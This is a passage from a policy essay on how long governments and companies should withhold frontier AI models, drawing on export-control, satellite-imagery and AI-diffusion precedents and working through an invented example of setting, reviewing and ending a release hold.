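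Release also helps rival developers. If the second-placed company is more reckless than the leader, or answers to a government without free elections or independent courts, narrowing the leader's advantage could lead to a worse concentration of power. Delaney and Acharya argue that if China stole a model able to automate AI research, its energy supply and willingness to build could tip the global balance of power in its favour. A lag that kept such a model from an authoritarian government for a year could justify considerable inequality elsewhere.

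This is a strong argument for holding back a hostile state, but a weaker one for holding back allies or the domestic public. Giving allies and the public access can also help a hostile state, which can buy access through false accounts and train on the answers. But a government can reduce that leak by checking customers, without limiting the model to 20 of them. The argument also holds only if courts, legislators and rival companies can still restrain the people who hold the lead at home. If a lag weakens those checks, it creates a domestic danger in place of the foreign one.

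### Access for outside researchers

Giving independent researchers and auditors the same models as company staff would narrow the gap without giving everyone access. *Model access for third-parties* lists many possible recipients but suggests that giving access to three to five organisations might provide most of the benefit. Some recipients would use the models to speed up their own work. Others would study the models, which may require training them further or seeing their internal workings. A reader of the essay argued that the added risk could be small if far fewer outsiders than employees had access, perhaps a fifth as many.

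This access depends largely on companies' goodwill. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 without safeguards before release, but a reader reported that Apollo Research had no version of Fable 5 without the strict limits on AI research. Readers disagreed over whether evaluators should reveal what access they have, since companies might dislike the requests that follow. Auditors have reason not to complain if doing so could lose them their access, so a law should guarantee it.

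Konwinski wants a larger project, a research commons with public and charitable funding, its own computing power and access to state-of-the-art models. Scientists could work near the frontier there without joining a company, though Konwinski accepts that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets.

### Disclosure and laws on internal use

Delaney and Acharya would require companies to tell the US government about their most capable internal models and how they use and protect them. This would make it harder for a company to build a secret lead. But if only officials see the reports, disclosure moves the advantage from companies to the government. Companies could also publish the date internal use began and a general description of what the model can do, while keeping methods and security details confidential. Rivals would still learn what is possible from the general description,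 which is a real drawback.

Existing laws cover internal use unevenly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares four laws and proposals as they stood in January 2026.

| Law or proposal | Does it cover internal use? | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | probably, when a company puts a system into service for itself | a general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, but full model reports only for models on the market |
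| California's SB 53 | yes, but it does not define "extensive" internal use | confidential risk summaries every quarter and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | yes, with the same gap | similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours and a register of developers |
| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | partly, since its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to outside access | code, training data and weights, if officials ask |

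Under all four, a regulator cannot ask about a model it does not know exists. Internal models also change constantly. A company might train one on its own code every day and connect it to new tools, with no single change large enough to require a new assessment. The summaries in California and New York do not include the underlying test results, so officials have to rely on the company's account of them.

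Kwon and Casper suggest basing the rules on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. These rules would target the risk well but depend on honest reporting. A limit on the total computation a company uses to run a model internally would be easier to check, but it could restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

One proposed enforcement option, forbidding public release until a company complies with the rules on internal use, could backfire. If the company kept using the model internally in the meantime, the penalty would widen the gap that the law was meant to control. Fines, or an order to stop the internal use, would avoid this.

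### Limits on internal use and published criteria

The White House framework reportedly limits a company's internal use of a model during the review, which lasts up to 30 days. The company would restrict its employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. But officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release, so a company could use a model for months of research before the limit began. The limit might not apply to a model the company never planned to release.

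Who gains power also depends on the kind of limit. Allowing fewer employees to use a model protects it from theft, but leaves it with a smaller and more secretive group. One reader of *Model access for third-parties* feared that even a company's own safety staff could lose access this way. Restricting the model's use in AI research, as Anthropic does for 14 days, slows the growth of the company's lead without hiding the model from colleagues, but the company loses time to competitors that do not follow the same rule.

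Congress could go further and require companies to let rival laboratories use any model their own researchers use. No company could then pull ahead just by having the best research tool. But weaker competitors would catch up, which could speed up AI development overall, and a hostile state would have more companies to steal from.

Published criteria would do the most to limit favouritism. In September 2026, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some details may need to stay secret, but warns that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture their regulators. Useful criteria would state what an applicant must show, how quickly officials must answer and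 who hears appeals. If naming the admitted applicants during the lag would attract attackers, officials could publish the names after it ends.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Access for outside researchers and auditors | independent experts falling behind | most of the public still waits |
| Disclosure of internal models | secret leads | the company keeps its research advantage |
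| Laws covering internal use | risks that rules on release miss | regulators depend on company reports |
| Limits on use in AI research | a lead that feeds on itself | competitors without limits gain ground |
| Published criteria for early access | secret or arbitrary selection | people who do not qualify still wait |

None of these gives allies much security unless it explicitly applies to them. The criteria could admit foreign hospitals, banks and power companies on the same terms as American ones, and the US government could promise them a notice period before withdrawing a model they already use. It could make an exception for emergencies, but would have to state in advance what counts as an emergency.

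Publishing criteria is the easiest first step, because the White House can do it without Congress or new technology. Limits on using new models for AI research would do more to counter a growing corporate lead, but a company that adopts them alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Those limits need a law that binds every developer near the frontier, and inspectors with access to unannounced models.

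## Making exceptions, reviewing the lag and ending it

Officials have little reason to end a lag. They get the blame if an attacker uses something they released, while the lawful users who wait too long are scattered and rarely complain together. US regulators have tried letting companies prove that a control is pointless, and they have tried restrictions that lapse unless renewed. In January 2025 they wrote a threshold for AI models that was meant to rise with the best open-weight model.

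### Proving that a control is pointless

US export rules let a company argue that foreigners can already get what it is forbidden to sell. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the evidence must show four things:

- the country in question can actually obtain the item;
- the supplier is outside the United States;
- the supply is large enough to make the control ineffective;
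- the quality is comparable, judged by function, performance, service life and similar features.

For a country such as China, the supply is large enough if it meets the country's military needs.

A company denied a licence has 90 days to file a claim, and anyone may ask the government at any time to lift a control altogether. Once the bureau accepts a company's claim, the Commerce Secretary must decide within four months. If the Secretary agrees, the control ends unless the President overrides the decision. An override lasts six months, during which the government must negotiate with the supplier's government to stop the sales. The President can add up to 12 months if the talks are making progress. If the foreign supply remains after that, the bureau must lift the control.

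This test seems to have fallen out of use, although on paper it is a good way to end a lag, because the override expires and obliges the government to do something about the leak. GAO found in 2002 that the government had not completed a study of foreign chipmaking equipment since 1987. The rules in force in June 2026 still list Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO members, among the countries to keep technology from, and the rules' list of items eligible for faster licensing is empty.

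One likely reason is that a company has to do the work of documenting a foreign competitor's output and a foreign army's needs, but its American competitors benefit equally if it gets a control lifted. The test also applies only to controls imposed for national security. The official reasons for the January 2025 control on AI model weights were "regional stability" and counterterrorism, so a developer could not have used the test to challenge it.

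The procedure is also too slow for AI. A decision and a fully extended override can together take 22 months, while open-weight models have recently trailed the best public models by four to eight months. The requirement of a foreign supplier also suits AI poorly, because an American company's open-weight model is as easy to download in Beijing as a Chinese one.

### Sharper pictures from space

American companies need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to operate satellites that photograph the Earth. For years these licences limited how sharp the pictures could be. In 2014 officials let companies sell ordinary photographs with a resolution of 0.25 metres instead of 0.5. But in 2020 licences still limited radar images, which satellites can take at night and through cloud, to 0.5 metres, while some foreign companies were selling them at 0.24.

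NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) explains why the agency gave up this approach. In 2006 there were 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems. Over the next 14 years, foreigners launched or planned more than 250 others. The limits had arguably pushed some companies to set up abroad. American industry could also be "no better than tied for first place" as long as the agency loosened the limits only after foreigners caught up.

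The agency's 2019 draft would have sorted satellites by how much danger they posed. Companies objected that almost every commercial satellite would count as high-risk. The final rule instead sorts them by who else can supply the same data.

| Who else offers comparable data | What the government can restrict |
|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers (Tier 1) | only what statutes require |
| Only other American companies (Tier 2) | it can order a temporary halt to imaging, and close-up pictures of other spacecraft need their owners' consent |
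| Nobody (Tier 3) | the same, plus special conditions that expire |

When a foreign company matches the capabilities of a Tier 2 satellite, NOAA can move the satellite to Tier 1. The special conditions in Tier 3 last one year. The Defense or State Department can get two one-year extensions if it proves they are necessary, and after that only the Secretary of Defense or State can ask for more. The government is supposed to use the time to learn how to hide sensitive things from these satellites, because foreign satellites will probably have the same capabilities soon.

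The expiry clause worked when the first set of special conditions ended on July 19, 2023, and NOAA removed 39 of them from companies' licences. Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing* (2023) reported that the Pentagon had not made a compelling case for keeping them. Until then, the radar company Umbra could sell data with a resolution better than 25 centimetres only to the US government, although its satellites could manage about 16. The new licences meant that officials had to persuade NOAA to keep such a limit, whereas Umbra would previously have had to persuade officials to lift it.

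Images of Israel have their own limit under a 1996 law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which forbids American companies to sell pictures more detailed than those available from commercial sources. The limit therefore depends on what competitors sell, but someone still has to check. Officials kept it at two metres until 2020, long after foreign companies had begun selling sharper pictures, and then changed it to 0.4 metres. Because the law counts only commercial sources, images that a foreign government gives away can loosen the general limits but not this one.

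### A hold outside the rules

Satellite companies held back images again in 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, and the 2020 safeguards did not help. Planet Labs, which photographs most of the world's land every day, began delaying its images of the Gulf by four days on March 6. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and included images of Iran. On April 4 it began withholding the images indefinitely, saying that the US government had asked every satellite imagery company to do so (Shakil, 2026). Planet expected the hold to last until the conflict ended, according to Ynetnews' *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely as US pushes satellite providers*.

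The government's request was voluntary, so it needed no finding that foreign pictures were unavailable, and it had no expiry date. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) notes that the government has never formally used its power to order a halt. Another large company, Vantor, told CJR it had received no explicit request, so outsiders could not establish which companies the government had asked.

The hold probably did little to stop Iran from choosing targets. Iran had its own satellite pictures, and several news organisations reported that it also got images from China and targeting data from Russia. Journalists lost much more. Washington Post reporters had to use Iran's pictures to assess the damage to American bases, checking them against older Planet images and less detailed ones from a European satellite. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the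 targeting problem" and doubted that an indefinite one added anything. Two-week-old pictures are of little use for hitting a ship or a convoy, though they could still help an attacker hit a building.

By early July, Planet was restoring its Middle East images, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported in late November that the U.S. government had asked companies to restrict images of the region because Iran might use them to target American troops.

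### A threshold that rises with open models

The Biden administration tried to build the availability test into the limit itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Developers in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could use an exemption if they met security conditions. For most other destinations, officials would apply a presumption of denial. Foreigners could still use the models over the internet, so the lag applied only to possessing the weights.

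To count operations, the rule gave a standard approximation:

operations = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of pieces of training data. Each weight takes about two operations when the model processes a piece of data and four more when the developer corrects the weights afterwards. A model with 1 trillion weights and 15 trillion pieces of data takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the limit. With 17 trillion pieces, it is just above.

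The bureau left out published weights, and it saw no point in guarding closed models weaker than ones anyone could download. It therefore let the threshold rise:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and C,

where C is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one, using the most efficient published methods. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer could freely export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. C could rise but never fall, even if better methods made training cheaper. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary, describes a scale that could "float upwards".

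The rule also covered two ways around the count. A company that started from an open-weight model could add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations of its own, or a quarter of C if that was more, before the control applied. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train it. Without this provision, a developer could have stayed under the limit by distilling a large model into a small one.

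The design had two weaknesses. C depended on average scores across widely used tests, and an average can hide a gap in one dangerous skill. GLM-5.2, for example, nearly matched Mythos Preview in mathematics but was far worse at exploiting browser flaws. C was also based on published training methods, but the bureau believed closed developers had better secret ones. A closed model could therefore use fewer than C operations, fall outside the control and still be stronger than any open model.

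In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it, so nobody learned how well the threshold would have worked.

### Working out the effective lag

An invented example shows how these devices fit together. Suppose a new model is unusually good at breaking into networks, and officials propose a 12-month hold. They expect an equally good open-weight model in 7 months. Defenders with early access need 5 months to fix most of the weaknesses the model can find. No one has leaked the weights. For attackers who can run an open-weight model,

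effective lag = the shortest of the rule, the wait for a substitute and the wait for a leak.

In this example, that is 7 months. Defenders finish with two months to spare, which helps if some repairs run late. From month 8 to month 12, the rule hinders few attackers, because most can use the open model. Lawful users can use it too, but some lack the computers or staff to run it safely and must keep waiting. The table changes one number at a time.

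| What changes | Effective lag | Defenders' margin | Months of hold after attackers catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 months | 2 months to spare | 5 |
| The hold lasts 6 months | 6 months | 1 month to spare | 0 |
| The hold lasts 3 months | 3 months | 2 months short | 0 |
| The open model arrives in 4 months | 4 months | 1 month short | 8 |
| The open model arrives in 15 months | 12 months | 7 months to spare | 0 |
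| Thieves publish the weights after 2 months | 2 months | 3 months short | 10 |
| Defenders need 9 months | 7 months | 2 months short | 5 |

If defenders need nine months, extending the hold would achieve nothing. Officials would have to speed up the repairs, start with the most dangerous weaknesses, or persuade the open developer to wait. A longer hold protects people only when the current one would end before both the repairs and the open developer's release, as in the row with a three-month hold.

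The seven months are only a forecast. A six-month hold fits that forecast but would be two months too long if the open model arrived after four months. Officials therefore need a way to end the hold early, as well as a sensible length for it.

### The clauses a rule needs

For the invented model, officials could start with a six-month hold. Defenders need five of those months, so an organisation admitted after the first month would still be repairing its systems when the public got the model. The exemption clause should therefore state what an applicant must show and require a decision within days. Export law has a useful precedent, a little-used fast track for sales to friendly countries in which a licence counts as approved if officials miss the deadline. An AI version could admit anyone who maintains widely used software and passes an identity check, unless officials object within ten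 days. Automatic approval would be too risky for a skill such as designing viruses, where one bad applicant could do enormous harm.

The review should come in month 4, when reviewers can see whether repairs are on schedule and still have time to change the plan. Annual reviews suited satellites, which take years to build. President Clinton ended the GPS error in the first year of promised reviews. An AI hold with its first review after a year would probably last longer than necessary. Reviewers need current figures for all three parts of the effective lag and for the share of users who have installed the repairs.

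The hold should end early if an open-weight model catches up. Officials have to choose the test for this in advance and have an independent laboratory run it. The test should measure the dangerous skill itself, to avoid the Diffusion Framework's problem with averages. Once an open-weight model passes, the developer of the held model could open access within two weeks. This gives the developer a reason to publish an equal model or encourage someone else to, so the rule should not reward a company for a release it arranged.

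Reaching the trigger should open access to the model on the company's servers, where the company can still withdraw it if the test turns out to be wrong. It should not automatically permit the company to publish the weights.

The hold should end after six months unless officials renew it. To renew it, they should have to show publicly that serious weaknesses remain, that defenders can fix them in the extra time, and that attackers still lack a substitute. Each renewal could last a month and need a more senior official's signature. Classified evidence could go to a court or a congressional committee instead.

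The main objection to automatic release is that officials may miss a deadline through carelessness or a government shutdown, and so release a dangerous model by accident. A single two-week emergency extension would cover most such cases. Release is the better default for hacking skills, which many defenders need, but for biological weapons it is better to keep the restriction by default and require a regular vote on it.

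These clauses should also apply when the government asks a company to delay a model voluntarily. Otherwise officials can avoid every deadline by making a request instead of issuing an order, as they did with Planet Labs' images and GPT-5.6.
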